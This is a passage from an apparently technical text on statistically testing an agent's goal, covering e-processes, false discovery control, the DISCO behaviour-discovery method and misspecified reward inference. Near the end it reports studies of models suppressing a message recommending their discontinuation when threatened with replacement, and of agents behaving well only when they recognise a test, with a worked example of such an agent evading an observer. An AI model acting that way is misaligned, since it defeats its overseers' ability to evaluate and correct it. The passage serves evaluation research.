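where $x$ is the difference between the two texts on that feature, $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed preference, and $\alpha$ is the fixed competence parameter. The added term is never negative, so the variance falls or stays the same whatever the data. The term $s(1-s)$ is largest when $s$ is one half. Pairs labelled by tossing a coin would therefore tend to narrow the posterior more than pairs the model predicts well.

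Fitting each weight separately causes another problem. Suppose the texts always differ by the same amount on one feature as on another, just as "get the coin" and "reach the wall" always went together in CoinRun's training levels. The data then contain information about the sum of the two weights but none about their difference. An exact posterior would leave the uncertainty about the difference unchanged, but separate fits reduce the uncertainty about both weights and therefore about their difference. By the time each weight's standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the standard deviation of the difference has too, so the auditor seems to have measured the difference even though the data contain no evidence about it.

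A narrow posterior can also be centred on the wrong answer when the behaviour model is wrong. Suppose a coin-seeker at the fork has a one-in-five chance of taking the exit on its first trial, and then repeats its first choice on every later trial. If it takes the exit first, then after 20 trials an observer who assumes independent choices and starts with a uniform prior over exit probabilities will estimate the exit probability at 0.95, with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

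The better evidence in *The Alignment Auditor* comes from predicting preferences and from training with the inferred reward. An auditor of a deployed model would have no true reward for comparison, but could still hold out some preference pairs and check how well each round's posterior predicts them. This check would immediately detect random labels, but it couldn't distinguish between two features that always occur together. That would require new prompts where they occur separately.

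## False rejections when many goal hypotheses are tested

Tests of many goals often don't need to be made stricter, although that is how statisticians usually handle many tests. If an agent can have only one of the goals on a list, at most one of the null hypotheses is true, so at most one test can make a false rejection. An observer who runs a separate e-process against each goal, and rejects a goal when its e-process reaches 20, will therefore reject the true goal at most 5% of the time, however long the list is.

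### The goals that survive

The goals not yet rejected form a confidence set. If $M_t^g$ is the wealth of the bettor against goal $g$ after $t$ trials, the set after $n$ trials is

$$C_n = \{\, g : M_t^g < 1/\alpha \ \text{ for all } t \le n \,\}$$

Ville's inequality, applied to the one true goal, gives

$$P(\text{true goal is in } C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\alpha$$

so the observer can report the set at any moment.

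Suppose the possible goals at the fork are "coin", "exit" and "left", competence is known, and the bettor against each goal divides £1 equally between the other two. After three trials in which the coin is on the left and the agent takes it, the bettor against "exit" has £64 and the other two bettors have about 51p each, so the confidence set contains "coin" and "left". If the agent then takes the coin on the right in three more trials, the bettor against "left" has £32, and only "coin" remains in the set. Narrowing the set to one goal still takes longer when the list is long, because each bettor has to divide the £1 among more goals.

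If the true goal is on the list and has the right behaviour model, the set becomes empty at most 5% of the time. An empty set is therefore evidence that the list or the models are wrong, though it does not show which. For example, if the bettors use even mixtures, an agent that turns left on every trial will typically empty the set after 29 trials, because it turns left more consistently than the model of "left" predicts. A non-empty set does not prove that the list is complete.

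When the agent's competence is unknown, the hypotheses "coin" and "exit" overlap slightly, because an agent with β = 0 fits both. For such an agent, the test with 1.6-to-0.4 bets rejects one or the other about 7% of the time. Either rejection does little harm because the agent pursues no goal. For any agent with β above 0, only one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the 5% limit on false rejections holds.

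### When several nulls can be true

Other goals can coexist. Arghal and colleagues' agent headed for a goal square but also tended to pick up a useless key, so "reach the square" and "collect keys" might both describe it. An agent might seek the coin in some kinds of level and the exit in others, so the observer has a separate null for each kind. A developer might also test one goal on many models, or on many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In all these cases, all the nulls could be true at once.

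Suppose a developer tests "coin" at the fork on 100 checkpoints, all of which seek the coin. Each test has a 1/64 chance of falsely rejecting "coin", so the developer should expect about 1.6 false rejections. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 79%.

Statisticians use two main error rates for a group of tests. The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false rejection. The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995, is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero if there are none. When every null is true, the two rates are equal because any rejection is false. When some nulls are false, the false discovery rate is easier to control. It suits a developer who will inspect every rejected checkpoint more closely and can tolerate a few false alarms. A developer who deletes rejected models would probably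 want to control the family-wise rate.

The simplest way to control the family-wise rate with e-values is to divide α by the number of nulls, $K$, and reject each null whose e-value reaches $K/\alpha$. The separate chances of a false rejection then add up to at most α, as with planned looks at a single record. With e-processes, the developer can check after every trial. With one null for each of 100 checkpoints and α = 5%, the threshold is 2,000. Rejection at the fork then requires a lead of six exits instead of three, which takes an exit-seeker about 10 trials instead of 5.

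### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's method to e-values and called the result e-BH. The observer ranks the e-values from largest to smallest, writes $e_{[k]}$ for the $k$-th largest, and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}\right\}$$

The procedure rejects the nulls with the $k^*$ largest e-values, or none if no $k$ qualifies. A single rejection still needs an e-value of at least $K/\alpha$, but the threshold for each null falls as the observer rejects more of them.

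The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the procedure makes $R$ rejections. Every rejected null has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \le \alpha e_k/K$. The false share is $1/R$ for each true null rejected, so

$$\text{false share} = \sum_{\substack{k \text{ true}\\ \text{and rejected}}} \frac{1}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k\ \text{true}} e_k$$

Each e-value on the right has a mean of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the mean of the right-hand side is at most α. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

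Benjamini and Hochberg's original procedure requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Otherwise, its false discovery rate can rise by a factor of up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.2 for a hundred. Dependence is hard to avoid when testing agents. The developer might run every checkpoint with the same random seeds, or give extra trials to whichever checkpoint looks most suspicious. As Ramdas and colleagues note, e-BH controls the false discovery rate even with such adaptive allocation.

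The table gives a worked example with ten checkpoints, tested for "coin" at the fork with α = 5%.

| Rank | Exit lead | E-value | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,024 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 40 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 22.2 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.25 | 20 |

Dividing α by ten rejects only the first two checkpoints, whose e-values exceed 200. e-BH rejects the first four because the fourth meets its threshold of 50, and the procedure rejects everything ranked at or above it. This includes the third, which falls short of its own threshold.

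Small errors in the e-values raise the bound on the false discovery rate only slightly. Wang and Ramdas point out that if the mean of each e-value under its null is at most 1 + ε instead of 1, the false discovery rate is at most α(1 + ε).

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target, which reduces its power.

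Part of the waste resembles the overshoot in Wald's test, because the amount by which an e-value exceeds a threshold has no effect unless the e-value also reaches the next one. An observer who knows how an e-value behaves under its null can multiply it by a "boosting" factor to compensate. Wang and Ramdas find factors between 1.3 and 10 in simple cases.

### A closed version that rejects at least as much

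Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, improve e-BH by checking a proposed set of rejections against every possible answer to the question of which nulls are true. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the proposed rejections and $S$ a possible set of true nulls. The closed procedure allows $\mathcal{R}$ if, for every $S$,

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} e_k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|\mathcal{R}\cap S|}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

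The fraction on the right is the share of rejections that are false if $S$ is the set of true nulls. The actual set of true nulls is one of the sets checked, so the false share is at most α times an average of valid e-values. That average has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α. There are $2^K - 1$ sets to check, but Xu and colleagues give shortcuts that keep the computation manageable.

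In the example, the closed procedure also rejects the fifth checkpoint, whose e-value is only 16. The tightest check is the case where this is the only false rejection of the five and all five unrejected checkpoints seek the coin. One rejection in five would then be false, so those six checkpoints' e-values must average at least 0.2/0.05 = 4, and they average about 4.4. Tested alone at 5%, the fifth checkpoint would have needed an e-value of 20. It is rejected here because the evidence against the other four is strong, which is acceptable to a developer who cares about the whole batch but not to one who cares about that checkpoint in particular.

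Xu and colleagues prove that the closed procedure never rejects fewer nulls than e-BH, and that every method of controlling the false discovery rate is a special case of their principle. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) has since used the principle to improve the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

The principle also shows why the false discovery rate is the wrong target for goals that exclude one another. Since only one goal can be true, only sets $S$ with a single member can be correct, and the observer can skip all the others. To reject nine goals out of ten, the observer needs an e-value of only 20/9, or about 2.2, against each of the nine. This keeps the false discovery rate at 5%, because a mistake would be only one of nine rejections. But the observer could reject the true goal up to 45% of the time. An observer who wants to know one agent's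 goal should keep the threshold of 20 for each goal.

Sometimes a developer wants to know how many checkpoints seek the coin, and not which ones. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, use e-values for a similar purpose, to bound how many of an agent's decisions were correct. In its simplest form, their upper estimate is

$$\sum_k \max\{\,1 - w(e_k - 1),\; 0\,\}$$

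with a weight $w$ chosen in advance. A true null contributes at least 1 on average and a false null at least 0, so on average the sum is no smaller than the number of true nulls. With $w$ = 0.1, the ten checkpoints give about 4.5.

### Stopping because of another agent's data

A developer who tests many checkpoints will want to stop when the results as a whole look clear, for example when e-BH has rejected twenty hypotheses. This decision uses data from all the tests. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, found that an e-process may lose its guarantee under such a rule, even if it is valid when the decision to stop uses only its own data.

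Their counterexample uses two records of the same fair coin, one a toss ahead of the other. A bettor on the slower record starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. After the first toss, the observer checks the next toss in the faster record and continues for that toss only if it is heads. The four equally likely final values are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so the mean is 1.25.

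Something similar could happen at the fork if two copies of a coin-seeker share their random seeds and one copy's log arrives a trial early. An observer who runs a second trial only when the early log shows an exit coming will end with a mean wealth of £1.60, even though every bet is fair, because the decision to stop uses information about the next trial.

This kind of foresight doesn't invalidate the test of a single null, because Ville's inequality applies to the maximum wealth over all times and so holds however the observer chooses when to stop. Dividing α among the tests is safe for the same reason. But e-BH can lose its guarantee, because its proof relies on the means of the e-values. In the worst case, its false discovery rate rises by a factor of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, the same as for the p-value procedure.

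Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Given the set-up of the current trial, all the agents' responses in that trial must be jointly independent of everything already recorded. Responses within the same trial may depend on one another in any way, and the observer may choose each set-up based on earlier results. The condition fails if logs arrive out of step, or if two agents share a memory that the observer cannot see. A developer who cannot check the condition can replace each e-process with an adjusted version, such as one less than the square root of its highest value so far. This is valid whatever the observer knows, but it requires much more evidence, because the original e-process has to reach 441 before the adjusted value reaches 20.

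Even when the condition holds, the developer can lose a rejection by collecting more data. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, illustrate this with two nulls. At α = 5%, e-BH rejects both if both e-values are at least 20, or one alone if its e-value is at least 40. Suppose the e-values are 30 and 15, and after another trial of each they are 15 and 30. e-BH rejects neither null at either point, but it would have rejected both if the developer had stopped the first test at 30 and continued only the second.

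It would have been legitimate to stop the first test at that moment, but not to go back later and use its highest value. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a case in which going back raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08α. The adjusted e-processes avoid this problem, but they lost much of their power in simulations with 200 hypotheses.

### DISCO and the search for behaviours

All these procedures start from a list of hypotheses, but an auditor of a language model often has to invent the list while testing. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. One model, the discovery agent, proposes patterns in the behaviour of another, the target. Each null hypothesis is that a pattern is absent, for example that at most 20% of the target's summaries of famous novels are longer than 100 words.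 Rejecting a null counts as discovering a behaviour.

Madras and colleagues first estimated the false discovery rates of five existing search methods that use no statistical test. The simplest prompts the target to describe its own behaviour, and the most elaborate has the discovery agent keep a research log and adapt its questions. The tasks included finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when an image model draws cats of a particular colour. The researchers checked each claimed behaviour with 100 fresh queries, and the methods' estimated false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. One claim from the self-description method was that an image model completed complicated symmetrical patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but the model got 99 out of 100 right in the check.

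The false discovery rate varied widely with the model used as the discovery agent. On the recipe task, a method that adapts its questions to earlier answers had a rate of 0.83 with a Gemini model and 0.08 with a Claude model.

Madras and colleagues then added e-BH to each method. They used half the queries for the search and half for fresh tests of the claims, converted the p-values to e-values, and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. False discovery rates fell to around the target, although some combinations on the image tasks stayed well above it. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were worded too loosely to test properly. With e-BH, the methods lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries for the same number of queries.

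Part of this loss arises because e-BH requires the number of hypotheses in advance. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses, so the observer has to set $K$ = 30. If the observer then tests only ten, every threshold is three times as high as it would be with $K$ = 10.

Setting $K$ to the number actually tested isn't safe in general, because that number may depend on the results. Suppose a developer tests one coin-seeker for a single trial at the fork, stops if the agent takes the exit, and otherwise tests nine more. The proof of e-BH requires the sum of the true nulls' e-values, divided by $K$, to have a mean of at most 1. Here the mean is 1.54, because $K$ is small exactly when the first e-value is large.

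DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, limits what the search can learn from the results so that it can use the actual number. It works in rounds:

1. The discovery agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. A new hypothesis gets a fixed statistical test before any queries run.
2. The system sends a batch of fresh queries to the target and calculates a p-value from the answers.
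3. It converts the p-value to an e-value by the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
4. It freezes the hypothesis if the running e-value reaches a ceiling, $e_{\max}$, or after a maximum number of batches. The main experiments used a ceiling of 50 and a maximum of three batches.
5. When the budget runs out, it applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses actually tested, at a level adjusted to keep the guarantee.

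The guarantee depends on four assumptions. First, hypotheses must not change once they are frozen. Second, the part of the system that chooses hypotheses must see none of the target's answers and only a broad band for each e-value, such as "moderate evidence". The designers can enforce both of these rules. Third, p-values must have a known distribution when the null is true, which randomisation can ensure. Fourth, the target's answer to a query must not depend on earlier queries, as in the condition for stopped e-BH. This is reasonable for a fixed model that starts afresh each time, but not for an agent that remembers earlier trials.

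Under these assumptions,

$$\text{false discovery rate} \le \alpha E_A + \bar K P_H$$

Here $E_A$ is the mean e-value of a true null that has stayed below the ceiling, maximized over the permitted numbers of batches. $P_H$ is the chance that a true null reaches the ceiling, and $\bar K$ is the most hypotheses the budget allows. The first term covers runs in which every true null stays below the ceiling. In those runs, the bands hide enough that a null's exact e-value cannot affect how many hypotheses the search tests. The second term covers the remaining runs by assuming the worst case. With a ceiling of 200, κ = 0.5, at most three batches and 30 possible hypotheses, the bound for α = 5% is 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and κ = 0.2, it is about 12%.

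The experiments on real models used a second form of the guarantee, calculated after each run from its results. This form limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no true null reached the ceiling. The chance that at least one did was about 3% on average, so the limit without that condition is closer to 13%.

DISCO averaged 7.1 true discoveries on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A comparable method that had to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance averaged 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less for both, far below the target. But on the symmetry task, DISCO averaged only about one true discovery, while the uncorrected research-log method averaged 2.25.

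A simpler rule, which declared a discovery whenever a running e-value reached 10 and did not correct for the number of hypotheses, did almost as well as DISCO. It made 7.9 true discoveries on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, also with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1%. It probably succeeded because many of the proposed behaviours were real. In simulations where real behaviours were rare, the same rule exceeded its target false discovery rate and DISCO did not. The main benefit on these tasks may therefore have come from testing the claims at all. The same discovery agent also designed the checks on fresh queries, so it could have repeated its own mistakes in them.

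DISCO tests behaviours rather than goals. For example, it verified that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one, but this is not evidence of what the model is trying to achieve. In CoinRun, a similar search might find that the agent runs past coins, but that would not establish which goal it has instead.

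## Errors when the behaviour model is wrong

Every error limit so far applies to a behaviour model, and only indirectly to the goal that the model describes. When the observer at the fork limits false rejections of "coin" to 5%, the limit covers agents that take the coin arm with probability 0.8 on every trial, regardless of their earlier choices. It does not cover an agent that wants the coin but behaves differently. Statisticians use the term misspecification when none of the models in a comparison describes how the data arise.

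### A coin-seeker that is clumsier than expected

An observer who bets on "exit" against "coin" rejects "coin" at £20, which takes a lead of three exits. Let θ be the agent's true chance of taking the exit. With θ in place of 0.2, the earlier equation for the chance that exits ever get one ahead becomes $r = \theta + (1-\theta)\,r^2$, whose smaller solution is θ/(1 − θ). The chance of ever rejecting "coin" is the cube of this:

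$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{3} \quad \text{for } \theta \le \tfrac12$$

| Coin-seeker takes the coin | Odds of an exit | Chance of ever falsely rejecting "coin" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as the model assumes) | 1/4 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 3/7 | 7.9% |
| 60% | 2/3 | 29.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

The agent in the third row still prefers the coin, yet the test rejects "coin" nearly six times as often as the 5% limit allows. With this bet, the chance of a false rejection falls if the agent takes the coin more often than the model assumes. It is 0.14% for an agent that takes the coin 90% of the time.

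A more flexible bet is more sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the observer uses the even mixture over all exit probabilities, and the agent takes the coin 70% of the time. The mixture converges to the true rate, and log-wealth then grows by about 0.028 per trial, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a 30% and a 20% chance of an exit. This growth is slow, but the test is certain to reject "coin" eventually, whereas the simple likelihood ratio did so only 7.9% of the time. As with the 29 coin choices in a row, the rejection correctly shows that the behaviour model is wrong, but the agent is still pursuing the coin.

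The test can also reject "coin" too often when a coin-seeker takes the coin at exactly the predicted rate. Suppose the agent decides only on every third trial and repeats that choice on the next two. Each decision to take the exit then multiplies the wealth by 64, so one is enough to reject "coin" if the agent had chosen the exit and the coin equally often before it. The chance of a false rejection is the chance that exit decisions ever outnumber coin decisions, which is 25%. The same happens if a faulty log records every choice three times, or if an agent commits to a route at a junction and the observer treats each of its next three steps as independent evidence.

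Nulls that cover every level of competence would correct the errors in the table, but not those caused by repeated choices. With the 1.6-to-0.4 bets, three copies of one exit multiply the wealth by 4.1, so three such exit decisions in a row raise it from £1 to £69. An agent with β = 0 makes its first three exit decisions this way 12.5% of the time.

### Evidence moves towards the closest model

Suppose the agent's actions really follow the probabilities $r$, while the null predicts $p$ and the alternative predicts $q$. If trials are independent, the log-likelihood ratio changes on average by

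$$E_r\!\left[\ln\frac{q}{p}\right] = D(r\,\|\,p) - D(r\,\|\,q)$$

per trial. In the long run, the evidence moves towards whichever model is closer to the true behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A Bayesian's posterior probability moves the same way, and it approaches certainty even if both models are wrong.

At the fork, the "coin" model is the closer of the two for any agent that takes the coin more than half the time. The evidence from the 60% agent therefore moves towards "coin" on average, but the test still makes a false rejection 29.6% of the time because it stops at the first lead of three. A test that would reach the right answer with unlimited data can still have a high error rate when it is allowed to stop early.

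The model closest to the agent's behaviour can also be the one for the wrong goal. Suppose the observer expects coin-seekers to be skilful, taking the exit 5% of the time, and exit-seekers to be clumsy, taking it 60% of the time. The agent is a coin-seeker that takes the coin 70% of the time. Its behaviour has a divergence of 0.32 from the "coin" model and 0.18 from the "exit" model. Log-wealth therefore grows by 0.14 per trial on average, and the test is certain to eventually reject "coin", the agent's true goal.

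The true goal may also be missing from the list of candidate goals. Suppose the observer shuffles badly and puts the coin on the left in 80% of trials. An agent that ignores the coin and takes the left arm in 80% of trials then gets the coin in 68% of them. The evidence for "coin" over "exit" still grows by about 0.5 per trial.

The worst case is a model that gives some action a probability of zero, as a model of perfect play does. If the agent goes to the exit even once, the test then permanently rules out "coin". A coin-seeker that goes to the exit by mistake in 1% of trials has a 50% chance of doing so at least once in the first 69. Bayesian methods have the same problem, since a posterior probability of zero stays at zero.

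### How much error reward inference can stand

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, have studied this problem without a stopping rule. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong models still lead to the right conclusion when data are unlimited. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann rule, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one as long as the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the agent must actually follow the Boltzmann rule, though its β may differ from the assumed one. If the observer assumes perfect play, any departure from it can make the conclusion wrong.

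At the fork, an observer who estimates the values of the two arms from unlimited trials of the 60% agent will correctly conclude that the agent values the coin more, even if β is wrong, because the estimated difference in value shrinks to compensate. The fork test instead fixes the values at 1 and 0 as well as fixing β, so any error in β changes the rate of false rejections.

Mistakes about how the agent weighs the future are more dangerous. Many models of planning use a discount factor γ, which shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that a mistake in γ, however small, can lead to an error of about 0.5, which corresponds to nearly unrelated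 reward functions. The same is true of mistakes about the outcomes of the agent's actions.

The proof about γ rests on rewards that cancel out. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. For an agent with discount factor γ, these additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant fixed by the starting point, so its behaviour stays the same. For an agent with a slightly different factor γ′, a remainder of

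$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$$

is left over at each step, and $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes. An observer who assumes γ therefore cannot separate two reward functions that mean very different things to an agent with γ′.

This argument allows any reward function, however contrived. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove the counterexamples, and a short list of named goals is a severe restriction. But mistakes about discounting can mislead an observer even when the goals are ordinary. Suppose an agent can stop at a waypoint worth 1, two steps away, or go on to a goal worth 5, ten steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, discounting over the eight extra steps reduces the goal's value to 0.84, so the agent stops at the waypoint. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 will conclude that the goal is worth at most about 1.5.

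Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee that a small change in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, an agent that barely prefers the coin and one that barely prefers the exit both choose almost at random, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite goals. This is less serious than it sounds, because an observer would have little reason to attribute a goal to either agent.

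Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they prove a worst case for continuous actions. For any data set, there is an agent whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward parameters are badly wrong. The agent in the proof has a sharply raised probability density at exactly the actions in the data, over intervals so narrow that its overall behaviour hardly changes, and few real agents would differ from the model in this way.

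Their main theorem is a reassurance that depends on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. If $\vartheta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\vartheta$ the inferred one and $c$ a constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds, then

$$E\,\|\tilde\vartheta - \vartheta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

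so improving the model tightens the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence on the right for particular mistakes, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, their formula allows a divergence of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative. In three small grid worlds with a goal, a waypoint and lava, the simulated agents either discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. In a version of the game Lunar Lander where the location of the landing pad was unknown, the researchers tested simulated pilots with wrong beliefs about engine power, pilots that were still learning, and a policy trained to imitate ten people. In every case the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model came closer to the true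 behaviour, and there was no sign that a small discrepancy in the model caused a large error.

These experiments measured a goal, but in each one the goal was a single unknown number in a known place in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that the distance between parameters poorly reflects how differently two rewards rank policies. Both objections seem right for reward functions in general, but they are weaker when the only question is where an agent is trying to land. Neither group gives an error rate for an observer who stops when the evidence looks strong, and the fork shows that this rate can be high even when the long-run answer is right.

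### Behaviour that depends on the context

Measurements on language models suggest that it is risky to measure an agent's competence in one setting and use the result in another. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the context in 11 simulated workplace scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They recorded unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Six features were strategic, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the AI's goal and the humans' goals. The other six included instructions about how to reason, irrelevant filler and the date.

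The two groups of features explained the behaviour about equally well. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, and telling it to act independently or to avoid acts that humans would disapprove of. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, although models varied a good deal. These measurements of behaviour do not reveal a model's goal, but they show that a behaviour model based only on goals and consequences would leave out much of what affects the actions.

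Järviniemi and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, which are easy to apply to the fork. If a change of context triples a coin-seeker's odds of taking the exit, its probability of doing so rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The chance of a false rejection then rises eightfold, from $(1/4)^3$, or about 1.6%, to $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%.

They also warn that adjusting scenarios to produce unsanctioned behaviour, as they had to do because it was so rare at first, can bias comparisons. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected the first version for its unusually high rate. To reduce this problem, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. An observer at the fork who adjusts the trials until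 exits appear should start a new count afterwards for the same reason.

An agent that reacts to signs of being tested is a harder case. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that when behaviour can depend on such signs, good conduct in a finite test cannot distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that does so only under test. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation. The model complied perfectly on those prompts but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same purpose implicitly. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are among existing ones.

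The agent can usually mislead the observer even if it fails to recognise some tests. Suppose it notices a test in 90% of trials, independently, and acts like a coin-seeker when it does and like an exit-seeker otherwise. It takes the exit in 26% of test trials, and the observer has only a 4.3% chance of ever rejecting "coin". If the agent never recognised a test, the observer would be certain to reject "coin".

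### Limiting what a surprising action can do

In 1965 Peter Huber proposed a likelihood-ratio test that allows for a slightly wrong model. The observer chooses ε and assumes that the true behaviour is within ε of the model in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. At the fork, ε = 0.1 allows a coin-seeker to take the exit up to 30% of the time. Huber's test limits the influence of any single action by clipping the likelihood ratio of each observation between a lower limit $c'$ and an upper limit $c''$.

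Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen α. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* solves this by turning the clipped ratio $\rho(x)$ into a fair or unfavourable bet:

$$\frac{\rho(x)}{E_p[\rho] + (c''-c')\,\varepsilon}$$

Moving a share ε of the probability from the lowest payout to the highest raises the average payout by at most $(c''-c')\varepsilon$, and the denominator allows for this increase. The expected payout per £1 is therefore at most £1 for every distribution within ε of the null, so Ville's inequality applies.

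At the fork with ε = 0.1, this bet pays about 2.46 for an exit and 0.37 for a coin. The bet is exactly fair if a coin-seeker takes the exit 30% of the time, so the chance of a false rejection at £20 is then at most 5%. But with an ordinary exit-seeker, log-wealth grows more slowly, by 0.52 per trial compared with 0.83 for the original bet.

The method helps most with models that allow no slips. Suppose the null is a coin-seeker that never takes the exit, the alternative takes it 80% of the time, and ε = 0.01. An exit now multiplies the wealth by 79 instead of making it infinite, and each coin choice multiplies it by 0.21. After a single coin choice, one slip is no longer enough to raise the wealth to £20. An agent that slips in 1% of trials has only about a 1% chance of a false rejection.

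The departure from the model may also change from trial to trial in response to earlier choices, as long as it never exceeds ε given the history. The agent that decides afresh only on every third trial violates this condition, because after it decides to exit, its next two exits are certain.

No test can separate the two models if ε is at least half the total variation distance between them, because some behaviour then lies within ε of both. This limit on ε is 0.3 at the fork. For the CoinRun observer who records only whether the agent got the coin, it is about 0.063, because the two collection rates differ by 12.6 percentage points. If the CoinRun model might be wrong by seven points, the test would be impossible, and the observer would need to record something more informative.

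A bet designed for the worst case can also be slow when the agent behaves differently. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) addresses this with a procedure that adapts as data arrive. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, the procedure has guarantees about how long it takes. Neither method helps to choose ε, so an observer has to justify the choice with other evidence, such as data from tasks where the agent's goal is known.

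### Widening the null

A robust test is one way to widen the null hypothesis. Whichever way an observer uses, the error limit holds for every distribution in the null and for no others, so the observer can ask which coin-seekers the null leaves out. Even the null used for the 1.6-to-0.4 bets leaves out the agent that sticks to its first choice.

A null can also be so wide that no bet which is safe under all of its distributions can ever increase the bettor's wealth, as Ramdas and colleagues describe. One example is exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the observations makes no difference. An observer can still test it by discarding part of the data or by taking the lowest wealth among several bettors. The test is useful because rejecting exchangeability is evidence that an agent's choices are not independent trials with a constant rate.

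Confidence sets of goals likewise need the true model to be on the list, as *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) explains. If it isn't, the result depends on the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose the list contains "coin" and "exit", and the agent takes the coin 70% of the time. If the numerator always uses whichever model has predicted best so far, the set will usually settle on "coin", since the numerator can do little better than the closest model on the list. If the numerator uses an even mixture of the two models, the set eventually becomes empty. There is a good case for running both versions, because the first finds the right goal but doesn't warn the observer that the true model is missing, which the empty set does.

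### Treating goals as forecasters

An observer can compare models by how well they predict, without assuming that any of them is true. Each goal hypothesis, together with its behaviour model, becomes a forecaster that gives a probability for the agent's next action. Under the quadratic (Brier) score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an exit and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an exit and 0 for a coin. At the fork, the "coin" forecaster's penalty is 0.64 after an exit and 0.04 after a coin, and the "exit" forecaster's penalties are the reverse.

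Choe and Ramdas devised an e-process for the null that one forecaster has been at least as good as another on average. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, give it in the form

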